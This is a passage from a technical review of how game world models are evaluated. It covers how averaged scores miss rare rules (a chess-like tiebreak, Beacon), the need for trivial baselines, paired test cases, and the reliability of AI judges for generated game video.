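| Move | Nothing | 96.2 |
| Move | Position | 90.4 |
| Move | Direction | 71.4 |
| Click | Nothing | 72.9 |
| Click | Cell on a familiar object | 52.8 |
| Click | Object | 34.3 |

WARC has learned more than a list of past cases, since the retrieval baseline predicts almost none of the moves in a new direction. But someone who understood that clicking a tile changes its colour would expect clicking the next tile to change that tile's colour too, and WARC often does not predict this.

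In another test, the researchers chose 32 mechanics, each active in at most a quarter of a recording's steps. For each mechanic, they trained WARC in the new game without the steps on which that mechanic took effect. WARC then predicted the withheld mechanic about as poorly as the version that learned nothing in the new game. A high score on common rules is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a rare one.

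Learning a common rule can make predictions worse where an exception applies. Once WARC has learned how a piece moves, it tends to predict that the piece will pass through the first wall it meets. At these first blocked moves, it correctly predicted no change for 58% of the relevant cells, compared with 89% for the version that did not learn in the new game. After five or more blocked moves of the same kind, it did at least as well as that version.

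MechEval's main score omits this failure because a blocked move changes nothing that the score measures. A separate measure does include blocked moves. It is the share of all cells that should stay the same but that the model changes. The walls make up so little of this average that it is 0.11% for both versions, despite the large difference between them.

The rarest rules are also missing from MechEval. The researchers excluded seven mechanics that occurred fewer than three times in a typical recording, such as picking up a key, because there would be too few later cases to score. They excluded reaching the goal for the same reason. Their results therefore cover rules that are uncommon but recur. Testing a rule that applies once per game requires specially staged cases.

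*One Life to Learn* (2025) compromises between a single average and a list of rules by averaging the steps within each test scenario, then averaging the scenarios. A long walk therefore counts no more than a single crafting action. This gives rare mechanics far more weight, but if there were 40 scenarios, failing one completely would still lower the overall score by only 2.5 points. Publishing the 40 scores, which are already calculated, would reveal the failure.

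### A model that passes the test and still loses

Code world models are programs that researchers can read, which makes it easier to see what one missing rule does. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a game's written rules and records of five games between random players. The language model wrote a program for the game and revised it until the program reproduced every recorded step or the budget ran out. A search algorithm then used the program to choose moves.

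In games without hidden information, the programs played about as well as the true game code. For games with hidden information, Lehrach and colleagues also tested the programs on 100 other games that mixed random and competent players. Four of the five programs had passed the original test perfectly, and those four scored between 98% and 100% on the new one. A score of 98% could mean a few scattered errors or one rule that the program always gets wrong.

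In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) constructed a case of the second kind. The game resembles chess but is played on a 5 by 5 board, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak for games in which both generals survive 100 moves, counting each player's moves separately. The player with more pieces then wins, whereas the game would otherwise be a draw.

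The tiebreak decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. It decides games between competent players much more often because they protect their generals. Aguilar Martín estimates that it decides about half of these games. That is probably too high, since separate counts found that only 28% to 43% of them reach the move limit.

A program without the tiebreak reproduces every step of any sample in which the rule never takes effect, so it can pass the acceptance test with a score of 100%. It is also at least 98% accurate on the states its own planner visits, because few of those are final positions with unequal armies. But a planner using this program scored only 40.4% against a planner with the true rules, counting draws as half a win. When both planners had the true rules, the score was 49.5% in the same set-up. Each score is from 2,400 games, and the difference is 9.1 percentage points (95%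 interval 6.5 to 11.7).

Aguilar Martín wrote the program in this comparison by hand so that it would differ from the true game in only one rule. In a second experiment, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from rules that left out the tiebreak. Nine passed the acceptance test, and for all nine, the tiebreak had not decided any game in the sample. These nine won 34.5% of their games, about 15 points below the fair rate. Other mistakes in the programs probably contributed to the larger loss. With complete rules, all 20 programs passed, and they won 47.1% of their games.

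Both experiments are good evidence that a predictor can have a nearly perfect average score and still have a serious weakness. They don't show how often this happens, because Aguilar Martín searched for a rule that random players rarely trigger but competent players often do.

### The danger formula

If a random game triggers a rule with probability r, the rarity, then N independent games all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. Suppose that leaving out the rule costs a player κ in win rate, which Aguilar Martín calls the play cost. The expected harm is the cost multiplied by the chance that the test misses the rule:

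danger = κ × (1 − r)^N

With κ = 0.091 and r = 0.025, this gives:

| Random games in the test (N) | Chance of missing the rule | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.055 |
| 40 | 0.36 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.007 |

Lehrach and colleagues used five games, which would offer little protection against an omission like this one, although they made it less likely by giving the language model complete rules. A 95% chance of seeing the tiebreak at least once requires 119 games. Only new games count towards N, so checking a revised program against the same recordings does not raise that chance.

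Danger is itself an average over all the samples a researcher might have drawn. Most samples of 100 games would expose the missing rule, but about 8% would not. A program that passes on one of that 8% still loses the full 0.091.

The chance of missing the rule is exact if the games are independent, but the loss in play was measured with one planner and one kind of opponent. (Aguilar Martín's danger curve uses a rounded loss of 0.12, so its values are about a third higher.) The formula also assumes that nobody uses a program once the test has exposed its mistake.

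Detecting a missing rule doesn't necessarily lead to a repair. Aguilar Martín showed GPT-5.4 models the results that their programs got wrong, including the correct winner after 100 moves. None of the 12 resulting programs contained the tiebreak that decides that winner. Nine had nearly everything else right and scored about 99.9%, so they would have passed a 99% acceptance threshold.

These models are now older, and even models in that family don't always fail this way. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), Aguilar Martín tested models on simple physical simulations, also built to study the problem. GPT-5 models correctly inferred a missing wall or stop in 105 of 111 attempts when the data included contact with it. But no model recovered a missing rule about a two-dimensional region in any of 156 attempts.

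### Small games with complete rules

Before constructing the tiebreak, Aguilar Martín looked for the same problem in three ordinary small games: a larger version of tic-tac-toe, the chess-like game without the tiebreak, and Trike, an abstract board game. He did not find it. Two language models wrote 30 programs from complete rules, and 23 passed a test of 40 random games. Those 23 were at most 0.8 percentage points less accurate on the states their planners visited than on the random games.

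Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 reachable states and 16,167 possible steps in ordinary tic-tac-toe. A program that had passed the random test made no mistake that could affect play on any of them, so in this case the perfect score proves that the program has captured the rules.

Random games are often a good test because a rule that skilled players can exploit usually comes up by accident too. Aguilar Martín tried several invented rules in Connect Four, and every rule that strongly affected play decided at least 12% of random games. The chance that such a rule would decide none of forty random games is at most 0.6%. Random games are a poor test of the tiebreak because random players seldom keep both generals alive for 100 moves.

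### Beacon and the missing competent player

Beacon, a game that Aguilar Martín invented, takes this difference to an extreme and adds hidden information. Each of two players has a secret type, 0 or 1. They take turns choosing between two actions, only one of which is safe, and an unsafe choice loses at once. If a player of type t has already made k safe moves, the next safe action is

a = (k + t) mod 2

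Players know their own type, so a competent player always survives. Each safe move also reveals the player's type to an attentive opponent. After eight moves each, the players guess each other's type, and a player wins by guessing correctly when the other guesses wrong.

Two random players both survive with probability (1/2)¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,536. Aguilar Martín wrote a model that infers the opponent's type correctly throughout the game, then reverses its answer in the final round. It made no mistakes in 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games. Against a player with the correct model, it lost all 1,200 games, while two players with correct models always drew. The play cost is therefore 0.5, and the danger is

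0.5 × (1 − 1/65,536)^2000 ≈ 0.485

Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent players using the true rules fixed the problem. That game reached the final round and exposed four mistakes, so the model failed the test.

But four mistakes in 8,190 checks still leave an accuracy of 99.95%. The added game helped only because the test rejected any model that made even one error. If Aguilar Martín had reported the average or accepted anything above 99.9%, the faulty model would have passed again. A learned predictor such as the defogger makes errors all the time, so researchers can't require a perfect score and would need to score the final round separately.

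Beacon shows that this failure is possible, but the repair is unusually easy there because every competent game reaches the one place where the model is wrong. A single expert game of StarCraft would involve only some of the rare rules.

A test can also miss some rules, however many games it includes, because it doesn't check the predictions those rules affect. In another experiment, Aguilar Martín hid the centre square of tic-tac-toe from both players but did not tell the language model. The model's program predicted every move's effect on the board correctly, so it got a perfect score on a test of moves alone, but its descriptions of what a player could see were correct only 2% of the time.

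### A case that nobody constructed

In *Twin*, Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between a test and later predictions in ordinary use. Their system plays ARC-AGI-3 by writing a program for each game, and it may act only while the program reproduces every step so far. Afterwards, they tested the final programs on actions the system had never tried in the states it had visited.

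| Test | Whole picture right (%) | Cells right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded steps | 99.4 | 99.96 |
| Untried actions | 70.1 | 99.56 |

Per-cell accuracy barely changes, although the programs get almost a third of the new pictures wrong. In the game wa30, the program reproduced 712 of 713 recorded steps. It predicted only 9.9% of the new pictures exactly, but got 99.2% of the cells right.

But requiring a perfect picture can exaggerate a failure. In the game cd82, the program got 43% of new pictures wrong, but almost all the errors were in a progress bar along the bottom edge. A separate score for each rule would distinguish a faulty progress bar from wrong predictions of how the pieces move, which neither kind of average does.

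Despite these errors, the system cleared 179 of 183 levels, partly because it repaired its program whenever a prediction failed. But the errors did hurt planning. Skoutnev and colleagues ran the same search from positions six recorded actions before a win, once in the real game and once in the final program. The search found a way to finish 159 of 174 levels in the real game but only 107 in the program. These results come from real games, but they concern untried actions in general, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from rare rules.

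### When an average is enough

An average is most trustworthy when the test games resemble those in which people will use the predictor. Suppose a rule comes up in a share r of both, and a predictor without it loses at most c in each game where it comes up. If a test accepts only predictors that make no mistakes in N games, the expected harm from that rule is at most

c × r × (1 − r)^N

Missing a rule does little harm if the rule is very rare, because it seldom matters, or if it is common, because the test will probably reveal the mistake. The harm is greatest at r = 1/(N + 1), where it is about 0.37c/N. With 40 games, that is less than 0.01 even if the mistake turns every win in which the rule comes up into a loss. Several missing rules could together do more harm.

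This guarantee fails here because the tiebreak decides 2.5% of the test games but far more of the games that matter. The same could happen to a StarCraft predictor if a bot used it against opponents with unusual strategies, or if the bot's own play led to situations that are rare in human games. An average over human games would then give the wrong weight to the rules that matter most.

Even a well-chosen average can't support the claim that a predictor has learned the rules, because it doesn't show which ones. That claim requires a score for each rule and the number of cases used to calculate it. Researchers could extend the test with early Reavers and Support Bays to every building in StarCraft's technology tree.

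A list of mechanics can also be incomplete. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* started from an existing list and found changes that it had missed. With the paper's final list, only 0.03% of changed cells belonged to no mechanic, which is good evidence that few visible effects are missing. The same check can't find a missing rule that only prevents something, such as a wall stopping a piece, because such a rule changes no cells.

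## Can rules be tested from generated game video?

When a predictor outputs a list of units or a grid of cells, researchers can compare it with the real game item by item. A model such as GameNGen outputs only pictures, so researchers have to work out what happened in the game from the pictures before they can test a rule. Health, money and remaining time may appear as a bar or a number at the edge of the screen, or not at all. A failed test can therefore mean that the model broke the rule or that the researchers misread an unclear picture.

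*StatePlay* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of generated video breaking the rules of a Street Fighter game. In one, a fighter keeps attacking after its health has reached zero. In the other, a fighter performs a "super art", a special move, without the full skill meter it requires. Any single frame could pass for real footage, because the mistake is a mismatch between the action shown and the fighter's health or meter level.

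### Appearance, mechanics and persistent state

Luo and colleagues divide the evaluation of models that generate game video into appearance, mechanics and persistent state. Appearance covers how the frames look and how smoothly they change. A common measure, FVD, compares statistical features of generated and real videos, so visible glitches can affect the score, but it doesn't test any particular rule. Mechanics covers whether actions have the consequences that the rules require, which researchers can check against a record of the real game. Persistent state covers whether those consequences last. For example, a model may correctly show a player picking up a key, but then show the key back on the floor when the player returns to the room.

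The record must be independent of the model. If a model generates both the picture and a health value, that value is also a prediction to check. In games with chance events, researchers also need fixed random seeds or repeated trials, since a result that differs from the record may still be legal.

Many tests of generated worlds cover mainly appearance and control. *WorldMark* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same movement commands in 500 cases. It measured whether the view moved in the right direction, how soon and how steadily it moved, whether places looked the same on a second visit, and how good the images were. It deliberately left out event-based interactions, so a model could get a perfect score without ever reducing a character's health after a hit. Its test of persistence covers scenery but not, for example, a player's inventory.

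WorldMark shows that picture quality is a poor guide even to basic control. On realistic first-person scenes, Yume 1.5 had the best picture quality of the ten models but was the least accurate and the slowest in responding to movement commands. Across the models, picture quality and response speed had a correlation of −0.82.

Xu and colleagues also guard against a video version of the copy baseline. A frozen video is perfectly consistent from frame to frame, so they exclude frozen videos from the consistency score and penalize them for not moving. Their scores come from fixed calculations that give identical results every time, which is possible because a program can measure the direction of movement from the pixels. Writing a program that recognizes whether a super art hit its target is much harder.

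### Predicting the state along with the picture

StatePlay generates video of the fight and predicts the game's internal values. Lin and colleagues recorded the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the original machine, and read five values from its memory: the timer, both fighters' health and both skill meters. They cut the recordings into five-second clips and trained the model on 10,000 of them. Ordinary play made up 60% of the clips. Wins, losses, successful super arts and super arts attempted without enough meter made up 10% each, so that the rare events appeared often enough for the model to learn them.

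One branch of the network generates video, and a much smaller one predicts the five values. The branches exchange information, so a predicted health of zero can influence the next frames. StatePlay receives the true values for the first frame and predicts the rest.

The researchers also trained three existing models, without a state branch, on the same clips. They then had two AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, label the main event in 100 generated clips from each model. A clip counted as correct if the label matched what should have happened.

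| Model | Similarity to real frames (SSIM, higher is better) | Correct event, Gemini (%) | Correct event, GPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY-World 1.5 | 0.352 | 41.7 | 38.3 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.240 | 48.7 | 58.3 |
| ReactiveGWM | 0.376 | 63.7 | 59.7 |
| StatePlay | 0.378 | 82.3 | 78.3 |

StatePlay and ReactiveGWM produce frames that are about equally similar to the real game, but StatePlay leads by 18.6 points on events according to both judges. If the clips are treated as independent, the standard error of this difference is about 6 points, so the improvement is probably real. Its cause is less certain because StatePlay starts from exact state values, which a model without a state branch isn't built to use. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of predicting the state from the benefit of knowing it at the start.

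Checking predicted game values against the emulator doesn't establish that the generated video is correct. StatePlay's predicted values were off by an average of about 5% of their range. Another version, which used a single shared network for both video and state, predicted values almost as accurately (a score of 0.943, against 0.947), yet only 64.7% of its clips showed the correct event, according to Gemini. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that the health bars and meters StatePlay draws are sometimes inconsistent, even though it predicts the underlying values accurately.

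The event labels are also coarse. The judges had to choose between a win, a loss, a successful super art, a failed one and ordinary play. They did not have to check whether a punch removed the right amount of health. The label for a failed super art is defined inconsistently. In the training data, it means that the move never starts because the meter is too low, and the fighter makes a regular attack instead. The judges were told to use it only for a super art that visibly starts and then misses, is blocked or is interrupted.

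### What a trivial model would score on StatePlay's test

Lin and colleagues report no trivial baseline for either the events or the values. A suitable baseline for events is a model that always generates ordinary fighting. The test clips are split evenly among five categories, and two of these, ordinary play and a super art without enough meter, look like ordinary fighting in the real game. If the scoring accepts ordinary fighting in both, this baseline would get 40%. The four models that had never trained on such a game scored between 41% and 44% with Gemini, about what one would expect if they mostly generated ordinary fighting. Relative to a 40% baseline, Gemini's scores give a lift of 0.71 for StatePlay and 0.40 for ReactiveGWM.

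An obvious baseline for the values is to repeat the opening numbers. If a timer starts at 99 and falls steadily by five during a clip, repeating 99 is wrong by only 2.5 on average. That is about 2.5% of the timer's range, half of StatePlay's 5% average error over all five values. Health and skill meters can change faster, so StatePlay may well beat this baseline overall, but its average error alone doesn't show that. Lin and Zhang's Scratch programs had the same problem with hidden variables.

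### Pairs that must end differently

*State World Models* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldState-Bench, a test with 50 cases. Each case has two versions that share the first frame, the action and the rule but differ in one hidden value, which determines how the video must end. In one case, the same action must open a curtain in one version and make a sign glow red in the other. A model that ignores the hidden value will get at least one version wrong.

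The picture doesn't show the hidden value, but the text prompt states it, along with the rule and the consequence that applies. The test therefore measures whether a model can carry out a rule it has just read, not whether it has learned a game's rules from recordings. The rules are also simple. In 42 of the 50 cases, the hidden value decides which object or mechanism responds, and the outcomes are always visibly different. No case depends on an exact amount of damage.

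Zhang and colleagues separate two questions that a single score would combine. "Change" measures whether the action causes any discernible event beyond camera movement, and "Comply" measures whether that event is the one the rule requires. Clips without an event that can be judged go into an "unclear" category and earn no credit.

An AI judge, Qwen3.8-27B-VL, decides which ending each clip shows and whether the forbidden ending, the one that belongs to the other version, appears at any point. The researchers tested each model with the rule alone and with an added sentence describing the required final state. The main results, in percent, are:

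| Model | Type | Rule only: required ending | Rule only: required ending in both versions | Rule only: endings differ | Ending stated: required ending and no forbidden one | Ending stated: no forbidden ending | Ending stated: both versions fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | Generator | 65 | 32 | 38 | 54 | 63 | 26 |
| LongCat-Video | Generator | 47 | 8 | 24 | 46 | 62 | 8 |
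| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Generator | 57 | 20 | 26 | 29 | 30 | 4 |
| MiniMax-H3 | Generator | 66 | 32 | 32 | 29 | 30 | 4 |
| LingBot-World v2 | Interactive | 48 | 16 | 38 | 44 | 76 | 14 |
| Echo-WM Flash | Interactive | 57 | 26 | 42 | 43 | 60 | 8 |
| FantasyWorld | Interactive | 34 | 8 | 30 | 35 | 81 | 8 |
| AlayaWorld | Interactive | 37 | 12 | 28 | 33 | 85 | 6 |
| InSpatio-World | Interactive | 19 | 2 | 14 | 17 | 92 | 4 |
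| Astra | Interactive | 11 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 96 | 0 |
| HY-WorldPlay | Interactive | 9 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 94 | 0 |
| Stateful Harness | Proposed method | 96 | 92 | 96 | 95 | 98 | 90 |

HY-WorldPlay and MiniMax-H3 fail in opposite ways. HY-WorldPlay almost never shows the forbidden ending, but that is because it shows very little, and 84% of its clips with the rule alone were unclear. This failure may reflect the controls more than any difficulty with rules, since the researchers operated the interactive models through their standard controls, and many such models are built mainly for moving around a scene. MiniMax-H3 always produced an event that could be judged, but 72% of its clips with the rule alone contained the forbidden ending at some point.

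In the proposed method, the Stateful Harness, a program applies the rule instead of the video model. The program tracks the hidden value, works out the result and writes an instruction describing what the video should show. MiniMax-H3 then generates the clip, without any extra training. Its score for getting both endings right rises from 32% with the rule alone to 64% when the prompt states the ending, and to 92% with the full harness. These are gains of 32 points (95% interval 16 to 48) and 28 points (95% interval 12 to 44).

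The 92% is therefore evidence that MiniMax-H3 can draw a specified outcome, since the rule is in the program. This division makes testing easier, because researchers can test the program as they would a code world model and then check only whether the video matches the program. In *Wizard* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a rule-based controller similarly decides hits, health and the waiting time between skills in fights before the video model draws them.

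### What guessing would score on the pairs

Zhang and colleagues report no trivial baseline either, but the paired design makes several easy to calculate. Assuming that each predictor draws its chosen ending clearly, the expected scores in percent are:

| Trivial predictor | Required ending | Required ending in both versions | No forbidden ending | Both versions fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
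| Frozen first frame | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Same ending in both versions | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Ending chosen at random | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

When answers are scored in pairs, a model gets no credit for copying or following a fixed habit, but random choice still gets a quarter of the pairs right. The best score with the rule alone was 32%, or 16 of 50 pairs. Random choice would average 12.5 pairs, with a standard deviation of about 3, so this score alone is weak evidence that any of the eleven models used the hidden value. Under the strictest score, the best model reached 26%, about the same as random choice.

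The other figures show that MiniMax-H3 wasn't choosing endings at random. It produced the required ending in 66 of 100 clips, getting both clips right in 16 of the 50 pairs and one clip right in each of the other 34. It never got both clips of a pair wrong, whereas random choice would do so in about 12 pairs. It apparently showed the same ending twice in 34 pairs and responded correctly to the hidden value in the other 16. But in each of those 16 pairs, at least one clip also contained the forbidden ending, so the judge may have been choosing between two visible outcomes.

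### AI judges and the engine's own record

How far these results can be trusted depends on how accurately the AI judge interprets the video. Zhang and colleagues had three people rate each of 102 clips without knowing which system had made them. The judge matched the majority rating in 91.2% of clips for the ending and in 86.3% for whether the forbidden outcome appeared. The corresponding figures for agreement among people were 90.2% and 80.7%, so the judge agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another.

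Even a small error rate matters because a pair counts as correct only when both verdicts are correct. If the judge misjudged 8.8% of clips at random, a perfect generator would get only 0.912², or 83%, of pairs right. The harness scored 92%, so the judge must either make fewer errors on the harness's clips or make some that raise the harness's score. The check covered only the harness, MiniMax-H3 and Wan2.2, so it doesn't show how accurate the judge is on the interactive models' clips, where it is often unclear whether anything happened.

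There is less evidence that StatePlay's judges are reliable, because Lin and colleagues don't report comparing them with people. Both judges give StatePlay the highest score, but their scores for the other models differ. Gemini's score for ReactiveGWM is 15 points higher than its score for Matrix-Game 3.0, while GPT's is only 1.4 points higher. This may be because Gemini processed the whole video and GPT received 24 frames, which could miss a brief event.

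Even when a judge answers correctly, the test can also miss errors because its question is too easy. *Programmable World Model* (2026) introduces *CombatStateBench*, which compares generated fights with the game engine's state. The model scored 98% on showing deaths, but as Luo and colleagues point out, the check accepts any visible dead character, so a video in which the wrong character dies would pass.

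Software that can inspect the game state directly usually judges mechanics more accurately. Luo and colleagues cite a comparison on games written by AI agents, with human labels as the reference. Automatic checks that ran the games had a balanced accuracy of 92.59%, against 78.41% for an AI judge watching video. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on correct and on faulty behavior, so a judge that approved everything would score 50%. These checks relied on running the games' code, but a video model has no game state to inspect. An engine can compute the correct outcome, but a person or program still has to work out from the images what the model's video shows.

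*PROWBench* (Huang, Lin et al., 2026) combines the two approaches. Its engine records where everything is and when each event happens, then supplies the descriptions or simplified pictures that video models turn into realistic footage. An AI judge checks frames from around each recorded event to see whether the action and its result are visible. A separate program finds the characters and objects in the video and measures how much they overlap with their recorded positions.

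The position check changes the ranking. In the 40 scenes with a verified first frame, LingBot-World 2.0 had the highest event success rate (0.727) but the third-lowest overlap. When Huang and colleagues multiplied the two scores for each clip, the model fell to fifth. A judge that only recognizes events can therefore give a clip a high score even if the action happens in the wrong place.

They also ran measurements on the engine's own pictures, where the true error is zero. Their tool for measuring camera rotation was still off by 1.1 to 2.7 degrees, compared with 1.7 to 3.6 degrees for most models, so much of the apparent error may come from the tool. AI judges could be checked the same way. If StatePlay's judges labelled only 90% of real Street Fighter clips correctly, 90% would be a better ceiling for the models' scores than 100%.

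PROWBench also tests persistence, checking whether people who leave the picture return in the right place and are still walking or standing as recorded. One model, CWM, placed returning people least accurately but showed the right activity 88.6% of the time. Each model's score covers only 17 to 21 events, with two possible activities. If most of the people should have been walking, a model that always showed them walking would also score well, so the test needs that baseline. WorldState-Bench and StatePlay's main test score single clips of a few seconds, so they don't cover persistence over a long game.

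### A test with an emulator

*BoxWorld* (2026) tests whether a model responds to the action by using pairs that start from the same scene but receive different actions. WorldState-Bench tests whether a model responds to the hidden value. An emulator would let researchers run both tests with a real game's rules. They could save a Street Fighter match, change only the skill meter or a fighter's health in memory, and run the same commands from each version. The emulator would supply the correct result for every pair, including the exact damage.

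For some rules, a short program that measures the length of the health bars could replace the AI judge, after being checked on real frames. Suitable baselines would include a frozen frame, the most common outcome in the training clips, and a random choice between the two correct outcomes. If a model beat all three on pairs that differ only in the meter, that would show that its predictions of what happens depend on the meter.
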